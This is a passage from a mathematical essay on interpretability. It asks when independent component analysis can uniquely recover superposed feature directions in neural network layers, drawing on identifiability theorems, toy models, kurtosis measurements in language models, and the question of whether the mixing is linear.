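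Wang and Seigal's own example of failure uses the directions $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$ again, with $b = (1,2)$. The criterion fails because

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\2&4\end{pmatrix} = -\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix} + 2\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} + 2\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The top left entry is $-1 + 2 = 1$, the two off-diagonal entries are $2$, and the bottom right entry is $2 + 2 = 4$.

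To see two models produce the same data, let $e_1$ and $e_2$ be exponential variables and $g_1$ and $g_2$ standard Gaussians, all independent. The models are:

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Directions | $(1,0),\ (0,1),\ (1,1)$ | $(1,0),\ (0,1),\ (1,2)$ |
| Source 1 | $e_1$ | $e_1 + g_1$ |
| Source 2 | $e_2 - g_1 + g_2$ | $e_2$ |
| Source 3 (Gaussian) | $g_1 + g_2$ | $g_2$ |
| $h_1$ | $e_1 + (g_1 + g_2)$ | $(e_1 + g_1) + g_2$ |
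| $h_2$ | $(e_2 - g_1 + g_2) + (g_1 + g_2)$ | $e_2 + 2g_2$ |

In both columns, $h_1 = e_1 + g_1 + g_2$ and $h_2 = e_2 + 2g_2$, so the two models agree on every draw. The sources are also independent in both models. In the second, no variable appears in two sources. In the first, $g_2 - g_1$ and $g_1 + g_2$ share both Gaussians, but their covariance is $1 - 1 = 0$, and jointly Gaussian variables with zero covariance are independent. We therefore cannot determine from any amount of data whether the third direction is $(1,1)$ or $(1,2)$.

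The ambiguity extends to every direction in the plane, not just two. Symmetric $2\times2$ matrices have three free entries, and any three distinct directions in the plane give three linearly independent matrices $a_ja_j^\top$. Their weighted sums therefore include every symmetric $2\times2$ matrix, so any $b$ satisfies the equation for some weights.

An example in which the criterion holds has six directions in four dimensions. Wang and Seigal take the four coordinate axes together with $(1,1,1,0)$ and $(0,1,1,1)$, and verify the criterion with a computer algebra system, but we can also do it by hand. The axes affect only the diagonal of a weighted sum. Off the diagonal, if the last two directions have weights $\lambda$ and $\mu$, then $bb^\top$ must satisfy

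$$b_1b_4 = 0,\qquad b_1b_2 = b_1b_3 = \lambda,\qquad b_2b_4 = b_3b_4 = \mu,\qquad b_2b_3 = \lambda + \mu.$$

- If $b_1$ and $b_4$ are both zero, then $\lambda = \mu = 0$ and $b_2b_3 = 0$, so $b$ lies on the second or third axis.
- If only $b_4$ is zero, then $b_2 = b_3$ and $b_2^2 = b_1b_2$, so $b$ lies on the first axis or along $(1,1,1,0)$.
- If only $b_1$ is zero, the same argument gives the fourth axis or $(0,1,1,1)$.

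Every solution is one of the original six directions, so a single Gaussian source causes no ambiguity.

### The generic limit

For a real layer nobody could check the criterion like this. Wang and Seigal know of no method that decides it in polynomial time, and the numerical approach they discuss takes a number of operations that grows at least as fast as $2^m$. They offer a rule based on size instead. It applies to generic matrices, which means that it holds with probability 1 if the entries of $A$ come from a continuous distribution, such as independent Gaussian draws. A generic $A$ is identifiable if

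$$n \le \frac{m(m-1)}{2}.$$

A dimension count explains this number. Symmetric $m \times m$ matrices have $m(m+1)/2$ free entries. Among them, the matrices $bb^\top$ form an $m$-dimensional family, because $b$ has $m$ entries, and the weighted sums of $n$ generic matrices $a_ja_j^\top$ form an $n$-dimensional space. If $n + m$ is at most $m(m+1)/2$, we expect the space and the family to meet only at the original matrices $a_ja_j^\top$. Subtracting $m$ gives the limit $n \le m(m-1)/2$.

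With one direction more than the limit, identifiability depends on $m$. Four generic directions in three dimensions are still identifiable, but seven in four dimensions are not. Sixteen in six dimensions may or may not be identifiable, and each outcome has positive probability. With two or more directions above the limit, a generic matrix is never identifiable.

For a layer with 768 dimensions, the limit is 294,528 directions, or about 383 per dimension. For the 512-neuron layer, it is 130,816, slightly less than the 131,072 directions in the largest dictionary of Bricken and colleagues. If that layer actually had that many generic feature directions, a Gaussian source could make them ambiguous.

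The limit of $m(m-1)/2$ applies only when one of the sources is Gaussian. Without a Gaussian source, the 2004 theorem holds, and distinct directions are identifiable whether there are 131,072 of them or ten million. So $m(m-1)/2$ is not the capacity of superposition or the largest number of features that ICA can tell apart.

If one source is Gaussian and the number of features exceeds the limit, $A$ is ambiguous for some choices of the other sources, but not necessarily for all. In the example with $(1,1)$ and $(1,2)$, the first model needed a second source with Gaussian noise mixed into it. Suppose instead that all the non-Gaussian sources are bounded, as in the toy model, and that $a_n$ is the Gaussian direction. For any $u$ perpendicular to $a_n$, $u^\top h$ doesn't involve the Gaussian, so it is bounded. In a rival model with Gaussian direction $b$, $u^\top h$ would be unbounded unless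 $u$ is also perpendicular to $b$. Hence $b$ is collinear with $a_n$, and $A$ is unique for any number of features. The generic limit therefore matters only if real features have unbounded values with a Gaussian part.

### Directions, distributions and values

So far "unique" has referred to the columns of $A$. But someone interpreting a network may also want to know how each feature is distributed (for example, how often it is active) and what value it takes on a given input. Eriksson and Koivunen's *Complex Random Vectors and ICA Models* calls a model *identifiable* if the data determine the columns, *unique* if the data also determine the distributions of the sources up to shift and scale, and *separable* if some matrix $W$ recovers the source values as $Wh$.

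They show that a model can have the first property without the other two. Their example concerns complex numbers, but it works equally well with real ones. Take the four directions $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$, $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$, non-Gaussian variables $x_1, \dots, x_4$, and standard Gaussians $g_1$ and $g_2$, all independent, and let

$$h_1 = x_1 + x_3 + x_4 + g_1 + g_2, \qquad h_2 = x_2 + x_3 - x_4 + g_1 - g_2.$$

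If we assign the Gaussian noise to the last two sources, the sources are $x_1$, $x_2$, $x_3 + g_1$ and $x_4 + g_2$. If we assign it to the first two, they are $x_1 + g_1 + g_2$, $x_2 + g_1 - g_2$, $x_3$ and $x_4$. In both cases the sources are independent and non-Gaussian, and they use the same four directions. So the data don't determine which features are noisy, even though the directions are unique.

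If two models have matching directions, the theorem of Kagan, Linnik and Rao implies that, after rescaling, the characteristic functions of matching sources differ near zero by a factor $e^{g(t)}$, where $g$ is a polynomial. Forré shows that if the columns of $A$ are linearly independent, $g$ has degree at most two, which corresponds to a shift and some Gaussian noise. The columns cannot be linearly independent when $n > m$.

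Bounded features are again an exception. If $h$ is bounded, so are the sources in both models, and their characteristic functions (extended to complex $t$) grow at most exponentially. Their ratio $e^{g(t)}$ can't grow faster than that, so $g$ must be linear, and a linear $g$ only shifts the source. In the toy model, the data therefore determine each feature's direction and, up to a shift, its distribution. Each feature takes one value on most inputs, and we can remove the shift by calling that value zero.

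Knowing $A$ does not always determine the feature values $s$. When $n \le m$ and no column of $A$ is a linear combination of the others, $A$ has a left inverse, and multiplying $h$ by it gives $s$. When $n > m$, $A$ has no left inverse, and different feature values can produce the same activation vector, as dark red and salmon do in the colour example. Even if we knew $A$ and every source distribution exactly, we could work out which values are more probable for a given input, but not which are correct.

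### Unlimited data and a true model

All of these theorems assume that the exact distribution of $h$ is known, which amounts to having unlimited data. They apply equally to two directions one degree apart and two perpendicular ones, although the first pair may be far harder to tell apart in a finite sample.

Features that are almost Gaussian can also leave the model practically ambiguous at the sample size we have, even if they satisfy the non-Gaussianity condition. Sokol, Maathuis and Falkeborg study sources whose distribution is a Gaussian contaminated by a small amount of another distribution, and let the contamination shrink as the number of samples $N$ grows. Their results suggest that if it shrinks at the rate $1/\sqrt{N}$ or faster, the data asymptotically determine only $AA^\top$, which the covariances already provide.

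The theorems also assume that the model is true. They compare two exact decompositions of $h$ into independent sources, and don't guarantee that a real layer has one. If it has none, there is no correct $A$ to find, but an algorithm will still return a list of directions. The theorems also don't limit how different two models can be when both fit the activations only approximately. This matters for SAEs, which never reconstruct the activations perfectly.

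The table shows what each result requires beyond linear mixing with $n > m$.

| Result | Conditions | Does it apply under superposition? |
|---|---|---|
| Features on the same line merge into one source | Linear mixing | As stated |
| $A$ and $h$ alone don't determine the feature values | $n > m$ | As stated |
| Kagan, Linnik and Rao: a direction that appears in only one of two models has a Gaussian source | Independent sources, no collinear columns, any $n$ and $m$ | If we add independence and distinct directions |
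| Theorem of 2004: the directions are unique | The same, with no Gaussian source | If we add independence, distinct directions and non-Gaussian features |
| Wang and Seigal: the directions are unique if no new $bb^\top$ is a weighted sum of the $a_ja_j^\top$ | Independent sources, no collinear columns, at most one Gaussian source | If we add independence, distinct directions and the criterion itself, which generic directions meet for $n \le m(m-1)/2$ |
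| Comon: the directions are unique | $n = m$, invertible $A$, independent sources, at most one Gaussian | No, since it requires $n \le m$ even in its extended form |
| Forré: the source distributions are fixed up to shift, scale and Gaussian noise | Linearly independent columns, independent non-Gaussian sources | No, since it requires $n \le m$ |
| A matrix recovers the source values from $h$ | Linearly independent columns, no noise | No, since it requires $n \le m$ |

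## Distinct directions and non-Gaussian features

Besides independence, the 2004 theorem requires that no two feature directions lie on the same line and that no feature is Gaussian. These two conditions are the easiest to check. In a toy model, we can inspect the trained directions and calculate the feature distributions exactly. For real language models, researchers have measured how Gaussian the activations look along many directions.

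### Opposite pairs

Elhage and colleagues trained toy models with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions at many levels of sparsity. Over a wide range of levels the models represented two features per dimension, because the features had settled into pairs with exactly opposite directions, $a$ and $-a$. Such a pair contributes

$$s_1 a + s_2(-a) = (s_1 - s_2)\,a$$

to the activation vector, and ICA treats the pair as one source.

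This failure affects only the features on that line. Harald Cramér proved that a sum of independent variables is Gaussian only if every one of them is, so merging two non-Gaussian features never produces a Gaussian source. We can therefore replace each pair by its merged source and apply the theorem to the lines. In the toy model, 60 features in opposite pairs occupy 30 lines, and 30 sources in 30 dimensions is the ordinary square case of ICA. The model is therefore not overcomplete, even though the layer represents its 60 features in superposition.

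Non-negativity and sparsity recover much of what the merging loses. If each feature is active with probability $p$, then among the inputs on which at least one of them is active, both are active in a fraction

$$\frac{p^2}{1-(1-p)^2} = \frac{p}{2-p}$$

of cases. At $p = 0.05$ this is 2.6%. In these cases the two features partly cancel. In all the others, the sign and size of $s_1 - s_2$ give the active feature and its value, as in the earlier one-dimensional example.

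Even with these cancellations, the data determine how each feature is distributed, provided we know that the line carries two independent non-negative features and that each is active on fewer than half of all inputs. Let $\upsilon(t)$ be the characteristic function of $s_1$ on the inputs where it is active. Then

$$\log\varphi_{s_1}(t) = \log(1-p) + \log\Big(1 + \tfrac{p}{1-p}\,\upsilon(t)\Big).$$

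For $p < \tfrac12$ we can expand the last logarithm in powers of $\upsilon$, and $\upsilon^k$ is the characteristic function of a sum of $k$ independent positive values. So $\log\varphi_{s_1}$ is a constant plus the Fourier transform of a signed measure on the positive numbers, and the same argument applies to $-s_2$ with a measure on the negative numbers. The logarithm for $s_1 - s_2$ is the sum of these two logarithms, and there is only one way to separate them.

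### One signed feature or two

That argument relied on knowing that there were two features. Suppose instead that the line carries a single signed feature, which is zero on 90% of inputs and otherwise uniform between $-1$ and $1$. Two independent non-negative features with opposite directions can produce exactly the same distribution. Each has to be active on 5.13% of inputs, with a density on $[0,1]$ that rises from about 0.97 to 1.03. This rise makes up for the large values lost when both features are active and partly cancel. No amount of data can distinguish the two cases, so ICA cannot determine how many features lie on a line, even if we require features to be sparse and independent, and any two that share a line to be non-negative.

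Some signed features cannot be split into two independent features. If the source only takes the values $-1$, $0$ and $2$, two independent features would sometimes be active together and give $2 - 1 = 1$, which never occurs. If we drop independence, we can always split a signed feature into its positive and negative parts, which are never active together.

Both readings appear in work on real models. *AbsTopK* (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2025) argues that many concepts have two directions, such as male and female, and that SAEs with non-negative codes split them into separate latents (a latent is one entry of the SAE's code, with its own dictionary direction). Its SAE keeps the entries with the largest absolute values, including negative ones. On sentences that differed only in the word "man" or "woman", a single latent of this SAE was positive for one and negative for the other. This shows that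 one signed latent can replace two non-negative ones, but not that the network has a single gender feature, because separate "male" and "female" features could lie on the same line.

Counting the latents of a non-negative SAE does not settle the matter either. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) solves for the best way to encode a single number with an idealised SAE that penalises the size of its non-negative code. The best solution never needs more than two latents. When the penalty is small, it uses one latent if more than half of the data sit at one extreme value, and two opposite latents otherwise, because the SAE's constant vector is at the median and the latents only have to encode the data on either side of it.

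We can apply this rule to three different lines:

- Two opposite sparse features have a difference whose median is zero, with data on both sides, so the SAE learns two opposite latents.
- One sparse signed feature has the same median and also gets two opposite latents.
- One non-negative toy feature that is active on 80% of inputs has a median of 0.375. It too gets two opposite latents, one for the values above the median and one for those below, including zero.

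A pair of opposite latents is compatible with all three. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* counts such pairs among the obstacles to identifiability, but they are harmless for ICA as long as we merge each pair and claim only to have found a line, not how many features lie along it.

### Triangles, pentagons and tetrahedra

Training also produces arrangements other than opposite pairs. Elhage and colleagues measured the fraction of a dimension that each feature has to itself and found that the values cluster at particular fractions, each corresponding to a regular shape. The table gives the number of distinct lines in each shape. Its last column shows the result of applying Wang and Seigal's criterion when one feature is Gaussian.

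| Shape | Features | Dimensions | Dimensions per feature | Distinct lines | Identifiable with one Gaussian feature? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | No, the features merge |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 | 3 | No |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 | 5 | No |
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 | 4 | Yes |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 | 8 | No |

A square antiprism consists of two parallel squares, one rotated 45 degrees relative to the other. Every shape in the table except the opposite pair has as many lines as features. If the features are independent and non-Gaussian, the 2004 theorem covers all of these shapes, regardless of their symmetry.

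Small changes in the data can move a model from one row of the table to another. In an experiment with five features, two dimensions and $p = 0.05$, Elhage and colleagues obtained a regular pentagon. They then made one feature rarer and left the other four unchanged. The pentagon first deformed, and at a certain point it collapsed into two opposite pairs and the model dropped the rare feature. ICA would find five sources before the collapse and two after it.

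Symmetry begins to matter when one feature is Gaussian. The limit of $m(m-1)/2$ directions, which is generous for a layer with many dimensions, applies only to generic columns, and training doesn't draw columns at random. In a space of 30 dimensions, random columns have no chance of being exactly opposite or of lying three to a plane, but the toy model's columns do both. Wang and Seigal show that any three columns in one plane break identifiability, however many dimensions the space has, so a single triangle or pentagon makes the whole layer fail the criterion.

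The tetrahedron and the square antiprism need a separate check. In a tetrahedron, three of the directions form a basis, and the fourth is minus their sum. If $bb^\top$ is a weighted sum of the four matrices $a_ja_j^\top$, then its off-diagonal entries in this basis must all be equal, so $b_1b_2 = b_1b_3 = b_2b_3$. Either all three coordinates of $b$ are equal or at least two are zero, so $b$ lies on one of the original four lines. In a square antiprism, all eight directions make the same angle with the line through the centres of the squares. For any other direction $b$ at that angle, $bb^\top$ is also a weighted sum of the matrices $a_ja_j^\top$, so a Gaussian feature could point anywhere on the cone these directions form.

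*Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer et al., 2026) explains why the toy model favours such arrangements. It proves that when the features use up all the available capacity, they fall into groups in perpendicular subspaces, and that each group forms a tight frame, meaning that the sum of $a_ia_i^\top$ over the group is a multiple of the identity on its subspace. In the paper's example, "rock", "paper" and "scissors" form a triangle, and "heads" and "tails" are an opposite pair on a perpendicular axis. If these five features were independent, ICA would find four lines in three dimensions.

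Elhage and colleagues suspect that the neat shapes are at least partly peculiar to their toy model. Even in that model, training stops near a symmetric arrangement rather than exactly at it, so the theorem may apply even though exact symmetry would rule it out. This helps little in practice, because Wang and Seigal construct sequences of identifiable matrices that converge to a non-identifiable one, and a matrix close to the limit is hard to distinguish from the limit with a finite sample.

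### The cumulants of a sparse feature

A toy feature is non-Gaussian, since it is bounded and is exactly zero on most inputs. But most algorithms use only a few summary statistics of the distribution, mainly the fourth cumulant, and a non-Gaussian feature can have the same values of these statistics as a Gaussian.

The $k$-th moment of a toy feature is $\mathbb{E}[s^k] = p/(k+1)$, and its variance, as before, is $\kappa_2 = p/3 - p^2/4$.

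The fourth cumulant in terms of the moments $m_k = \mathbb{E}[s^k]$ is $m_4 - 4m_3m_1 - 3m_2^2 + 12m_2m_1^2 - 6m_1^4$, which gives

$$\kappa_4 = \frac{p}{5} - \frac{p^2}{2} - \frac{p^2}{3} + p^3 - \frac{3p^4}{8} = \frac{p}{5} - \frac{5p^2}{6} + p^3 - \frac{3p^4}{8}.$$

The third cumulant, which measures asymmetry, simplifies to $\kappa_3 = p(1-p)^2/4$. Skewness is $\kappa_3/\kappa_2^{3/2}$ and excess kurtosis is $\kappa_4/\kappa_2^2$, where $\kappa_2$ is the variance. Both are zero for a Gaussian.

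| $p$ | Skewness | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 12.9 | 175 |
| 0.05 | 5.6 | 31 |
| 0.1 | 3.7 | 13 |
| 0.3 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| 0.41 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | −0.6 |
| 1 | 0 | −1.2 |

For small $p$ the excess kurtosis is roughly $1.8/p$, so sparse features are very far from Gaussian. As $p$ grows, the excess kurtosis falls, crosses zero near $p = 0.41$ and becomes negative. At the crossing, the fourth cumulant is zero, as it is for a Gaussian, even though the feature is zero on about 59% of inputs and its distribution is clearly not Gaussian.

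A method that relies on fourth cumulants then misses the feature. Wang and Seigal have an algorithm of this kind, based on the fourth-order cumulants of $h$, which form an array with four indices:

$$\sum_{j} \kappa_4(s_j)\; a_j\otimes a_j\otimes a_j\otimes a_j.$$

Each entry of $a_j \otimes a_j \otimes a_j \otimes a_j$ is a product of four entries of $a_j$. The algorithm splits the array into its terms and recovers a direction from each. A feature with $\kappa_4 = 0$ contributes no term, so the algorithm's guarantee requires every non-Gaussian source to have a non-zero fourth cumulant.

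In the toy model, third cumulants would help where the fourth cumulant is zero, because $\kappa_3$ is positive for every $p$ below 1. They would not help with an opposite pair of equally distributed features, because the third cumulants of $s_1$ and $-s_2$ cancel. If both features in the pair have $p$ near 0.41, the merged source has neither skewness nor excess kurtosis, although the theorem still guarantees that its line is unique. The value of $p$ at which excess kurtosis crosses zero depends on how the active values are distributed, and it is 0.21 for a feature that is simply on or off.

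### What mixing does to kurtosis

A researcher can't measure the kurtosis of $s_j$ directly and has to project $h$ onto some direction $u$ instead. If all the features have the same distribution, with excess kurtosis $K$, then cumulants add and the projection has excess kurtosis

$$K(u) = K\,\frac{\sum_j (u^\top a_j)^4}{\big(\sum_j (u^\top a_j)^2\big)^2}.$$

Mixing can make the excess kurtosis $K(u)$ the same in every direction $u$ when the features are arranged symmetrically. In the triangle, where $u$ is at an angle $\theta$ to one feature, the squared cosines of the angles between $u$ and the three features sum to $3/2$, and the fourth powers of the cosines sum to $9/8$. Neither sum depends on $\theta$, so $K(u) = K/2$ everywhere. With $p = 0.05$, the excess kurtosis is about 16 in all directions. The data are strongly non-Gaussian, and a scatter plot shows three spokes, but kurtosis does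 not identify their directions. The third cumulant does, because the sum of the cubes is $\tfrac34\cos 3\theta$, which peaks at the three feature directions.

For a pentagon of equal features, the second, third and fourth cumulants are the same in every direction, but the fifth varies. Triangles and pentagons satisfy the uniqueness theorem, but methods based on fourth cumulants can't identify their directions because of their symmetry. Kurtosis does work for the tetrahedron, where it is highest along the four true lines. Generic directions don't have this problem, and the results that Wang and Seigal cite imply that fourth cumulants could in principle determine about 19 million of them in a layer of 768 dimensions.

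The other effect is dilution. By the central limit theorem, a sum of many independent terms looks nearly Gaussian, and each projection of $h$ is such a sum. Take $m = 768$, $n = 7{,}680$ and $p = 0.01$, with feature directions of length 1 drawn at random. Along a random $u$, the squares $(u^\top a_j)^2$ have mean $1/m$ and the fourth powers have mean $3/(m(m+2))$. The two sums are then about 10 and 0.039, and

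$$K(u) \approx 175 \times \frac{0.039}{10^2} \approx 0.07.$$

Along a true direction, the feature itself adds 1 to each sum:

$$K(a_i) \approx 175 \times \frac{1.039}{11^2} \approx 1.5.$$

So if a feature has an excess kurtosis of 175, the activations projected onto its direction have less than a hundredth of that, because the other 7,679 features contribute ten-elevenths of the variance along that direction. The excess kurtosis is still about 22 times higher along the true direction than along a random one. A million activation vectors are enough to detect this difference, since the standard error of excess kurtosis for nearly Gaussian data is then about 0.005.

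The margin shrinks quickly as features are added. With 76,800 features in the same 768 dimensions, the excess kurtosis is about 0.024 along a true direction and 0.007 along a random one. A million samples would barely be enough to distinguish one true direction from one random one, and an algorithm that searches the 768-dimensional space for the highest excess kurtosis would also find many accidental peaks. The uniqueness theorem holds in both cases because it assumes unlimited data.

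### Gaussian noise

Real activations may contain noise, giving $h = As + g$ with $g$ Gaussian and independent of the features. The theorem then seems not to apply, because Gaussian noise in many dimensions amounts to many Gaussian sources, and two are enough to make $A$ unidentifiable.

But only the Gaussian part becomes ambiguous, and the non-Gaussian columns remain unique by the theorem of Kagan, Linnik and Rao. The differencing proof still works because Gaussian noise with covariance $\Sigma$ adds only the quadratic term $-\tfrac12 u^\top\Sigma u$ to the log characteristic function, and three further differences remove any quadratic.

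Gaussian noise makes the features' distributions ambiguous, since some of it may belong to the features themselves. It also makes estimation harder, because it adds to the variance of a projection but not to its fourth cumulant. Noise with as much variance as the features divides the excess kurtosis by four. In the example with 7,680 features, the excess kurtosis along a true direction would fall from 1.5 to about 0.4. The theorem applies only to noise that is Gaussian and independent of the features, and the structured residuals of SAEs may not meet those conditions.

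### Measurements in language models

Liu and Han measured non-Gaussianity in GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base. For each layer, they scaled a million activation vectors to length 1, projected them onto random directions, directions from public SAEs and ICA directions, and calculated the excess kurtosis of each projection. In all three models, excess kurtosis was close to zero for the random directions (32,768 per layer), clearly higher for the SAE directions, and higher still for the ICA directions.

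ICA is expected to rank first because it searches for non-Gaussian directions, so the comparison between SAE directions and random ones is more informative. Differences in the length of activation vectors can't explain the kurtosis, because they would raise it in every direction, and random directions have low values. The scaling would also have removed this effect.

Liu and Han also list the excess kurtosis of 150 ICA components, sampled at random from the layers and embeddings of the three models:

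| Model | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | −1.1 | 23.5 | 298 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.2 | 17 | 234 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B Base | 0.5 | 22 | 268 |

GPT-2 Small has 768 dimensions, so we can compare it with the dilution example. An excess kurtosis of 23.5 is far above the example's 1.5. With 7,680 equally strong features, each would have to be active on only about one token in 1,500 to reach 23.5. The comparison is rough because real features probably differ in strength and an ICA direction can tilt away from interfering features, which raises its kurtosis. Still, these values suggest that many directions in real layers are much less diluted than those in the example.

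Ten of the 150 components were less distinctive, with an excess kurtosis between $-1.2$ and $1.2$. The annotators found no reliable label for eight components in the whole sample, and six of those were among these ten. They gave a high-confidence label to only one of the ten. These directions may be arbitrary, since ICA returns as many directions as requested even if the layer has fewer non-Gaussian ones. They could also be real features that are nearly Gaussian and hard to recognise from a few extreme examples.

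Liu and Han also measured how many of the most recent tokens a model must be given before a component responds as it does with the full context. Components that needed more context tended to have lower excess kurtosis, with rank correlations between $-0.41$ and $-0.50$ in the three models. The non-Gaussian premise is therefore less secure for features that reflect a broad context than for features tied to particular words.

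Liu and Han provide evidence for one premise of the overcomplete model, that real activations have many strongly non-Gaussian directions. These measurements don't test the model itself, because the method fits at most $m$ components, and fewer when a layer is difficult. High kurtosis also doesn't show that the components are independent.

### Dense features

Features that are active much of the time are the most likely to violate the premise of non-Gaussianity, since sparsity makes the toy features so clearly non-Gaussian. SAEs do find such latents. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo et al., 2025) studied latents active on more than 10% of tokens, mainly in Gemma 2 2B.

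They first tested whether dense latents are a side effect of SAE training. They removed the subspace spanned by the dense latents from the activations of one late layer and trained a new SAE on what was left. It learned almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the subspace of an equal number of sparse latents, dense latents appeared as before. So the density seems to come from the activations, not the training procedure.

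Most latents active on more than 30% of tokens also had a near-opposite partner. Sun and colleagues compared each latent with every other, multiplied the cosine similarity of their encoder directions by that of their decoder directions, and took the highest product as the latent's score. A latent with an exact opposite scores 1, and most of these very dense latents scored above 0.9. Dorrell's rule predicts such pairs for any dense variable on a line. Dorrell adds that the pairs disappear when the SAE can use negative values. This favours reading each pair as one signed variable, though it makes no difference for ICA.

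Some of the dense latents have recognisable functions. They track the distance from the start of a sentence, paragraph or context, distinguish content words from function words, affect how uncertain the model's next prediction is, or promote tokens that begin with a certain letter. A dense latent need not be Gaussian. If a variable rises steadily with position in the context, its values are spread almost evenly, and its excess kurtosis is about $-1.2$. A variable that mainly separates two classes of words has two peaks. ICA could identify the directions of both, although an algorithm that detects only heavy tails would miss them.

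A nearly Gaussian feature would more plausibly sum many small pieces of evidence. Sun and colleagues suspect that some dense latents are noisy sums of sparse features, which is how a nearly Gaussian variable would arise, though they explain fewer than half of the dense latents they found. They also warn that dense latents may span the right subspace without aligning with the true directions in it. They attribute this to how often dense latents are active together, but Gaussian features would produce the same failure, because any rotation within their subspace could fit equally well.

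Even then, the sparse features, which make up most of any SAE dictionary, would keep their unique directions as long as they are independent of each other and of the dense features.

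## Is the mixing exactly linear?

The uniqueness argument starts from the equation $h = As$, which holds only if the layer meets three conditions. Each feature must add the same vector whatever other features are active, so "written in French" has to change the activation vector in the same way for a recipe as for a poem. That vector must grow in proportion to the feature's value without changing direction. And the features must account for all of $h$, apart from a constant vector and independent Gaussian noise, which the theorem allows.

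These conditions must hold exactly, because the theorem doesn't cover a layer that is only nearly linear. If the mixing can be any function, independence doesn't identify the features.

### Non-linear mixing

Suppose $s_1$ and $s_2$ are independent exponential variables with mean 1, and the recordings are $h_1 = s_1 + s_2$ and $h_2 = s_2$. This is a linear mixture of non-Gaussian sources, so ICA can recover both. But consider the total $t = s_1 + s_2$ and the share $r = s_2/(s_1+s_2)$. The joint density of $s_1$ and $s_2$ is $e^{-(s_1+s_2)}$, and changing variables turns it into $te^{-t}$, which doesn't involve $r$. So $t$ and $r$ are independent too, and

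$$h_1 = t, \qquad h_2 = t\,r.$$

Both descriptions use two independent, non-Gaussian sources and fit the data perfectly. The only objection to $t$ and $r$ is that $h_2$ is their product, not a weighted sum.

Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen proved in 1999 that rival descriptions of this kind always exist. For any two random variables $h_1$ and $h_2$, they constructed a function of both that is independent of $h_1$. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) points out the absurd consequence that we could take any recorded variable to be one of the sources. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) describes the general recipe, which goes back to Darmois. It replaces $h_1$ with the probability of a value no larger than $h_1$, then $h_2$ with the probability of a value no larger than $h_2$ given $h_1$, and so on through all $m$ coordinates.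 Each new variable is uniform between 0 and 1 whatever the earlier ones are, so they are all independent. Taking the coordinates in a different order gives a different set of sources.

Non-Gaussianity doesn't help here, because a non-linear function can give a source any continuous distribution. The recipe works even if the true features are dependent, as Gresele and colleagues note. Any layer whose activations have a continuous distribution therefore has a description with exactly $m$ independent features, and we couldn't tell whether it was in superposition.

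One way to restore identifiability is to observe an extra variable, such as a class label or a time stamp, that makes the sources independent once we know its value. Gresele and colleagues instead restrict the mixing function by requiring that small changes in different sources move $h$ in perpendicular directions. This restriction can't be used for superposition, because the feature directions can't all be perpendicular.

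### Reasons to expect linearity

Elhage and colleagues give three arguments for linear representations. A neuron that matches its input against a template produces a larger output for a better match, so a simple algorithm would compute graded values along a direction anyway. A neuron in the next layer can pick out a linearly represented feature in one step, but decoding a non-linear code would take several layers. A network that uses a separate direction for each feature can apply what it has learned about one feature to inputs far from its training examples.

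These are good reasons for networks to be roughly linear, but they don't make exact linearity likely, because a neuron can still detect a feature whose contribution varies slightly with context.

Klindt and colleagues tested additivity directly in a vision model, ViT-B/16. They used GPT-4 to generate an image of an elephant, one of a pink ball and one of both, then compared the sum of the first two activation vectors with the third. They did the same with photographs of a dog, a cat and both together. They measured closeness by cosine similarity, which is 1 if two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Over ten examples, the sum was significantly closer to the combined image's vector than the two single-object vectors were to each other ($p < 10^{-5}$). The same comparison on raw pixels found no significant difference ($p \approx 0.88$), so the additivity comes from the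 network rather than the images.

But the baseline in this test is easy to beat. Suppose the two single-object vectors are perpendicular and equally long, and the ball has no effect on the network's output whenever an elephant is present. The combined image then has the same vector as the elephant alone, yet its cosine similarity with the sum is 0.71, far above the baseline of 0. Cosine similarity also doesn't depend on length, so the test can't detect a contribution that shrinks when other objects appear.

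A more demanding test estimates a vector for each value of a concept and uses these vectors to classify combinations left out of the estimate. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) applied this test to several pretrained vision models. All of them exceeded 90% accuracy for one concept in a set of animal images, but results varied between concepts, and no model reached the perfect score that ideally linear representations would give. The paper calls this partial linearity.

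Being able to read a feature with a linear function is even weaker evidence that the mixing is linear. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) calls an encoder linearly compositional if a linear map plus a constant produces scores from which we can read every concept. We can read $s$ perfectly from the first coordinate of the two-dimensional code $h = (s, s^2)$, but $h$ is not a linear function of $s$.

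### Classifiers with enough dimensions and with too few

Klindt and colleagues also had a theoretical reason to expect linearity, but their theorem assumed as many latent variables as dimensions. *Complete or Sparse* (Zhou and Klindt, 2026) drops that assumption.

In their set-up, latent variables $s$ determine an input through a fixed, invertible function that may be highly non-linear. A network turns the input into an activation vector $h(s)$ with $m$ entries and predicts a label from it. The true and predicted label probabilities are

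$$P(y \mid s) = \mathrm{softmax}(Vs), \qquad Q(y \mid s) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(R\,h(s)\big),$$

where softmax exponentiates a list of scores and divides by their total. The matrix $V$ belongs to the world, while the network learns $R$ and the function $h$. Adding the same number to every score changes nothing, so we can assume that the columns of $V$ sum to zero. The rank $d$ of $V$ is then the number of separate linear combinations of latent variables that affect the labels.

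If $m \ge d$, Zhou and Klindt prove that every network with the lowest possible prediction loss satisfies

$$h(s) = As + \nu(s), \qquad RA = V, \qquad R\,\nu(s) = 0.$$

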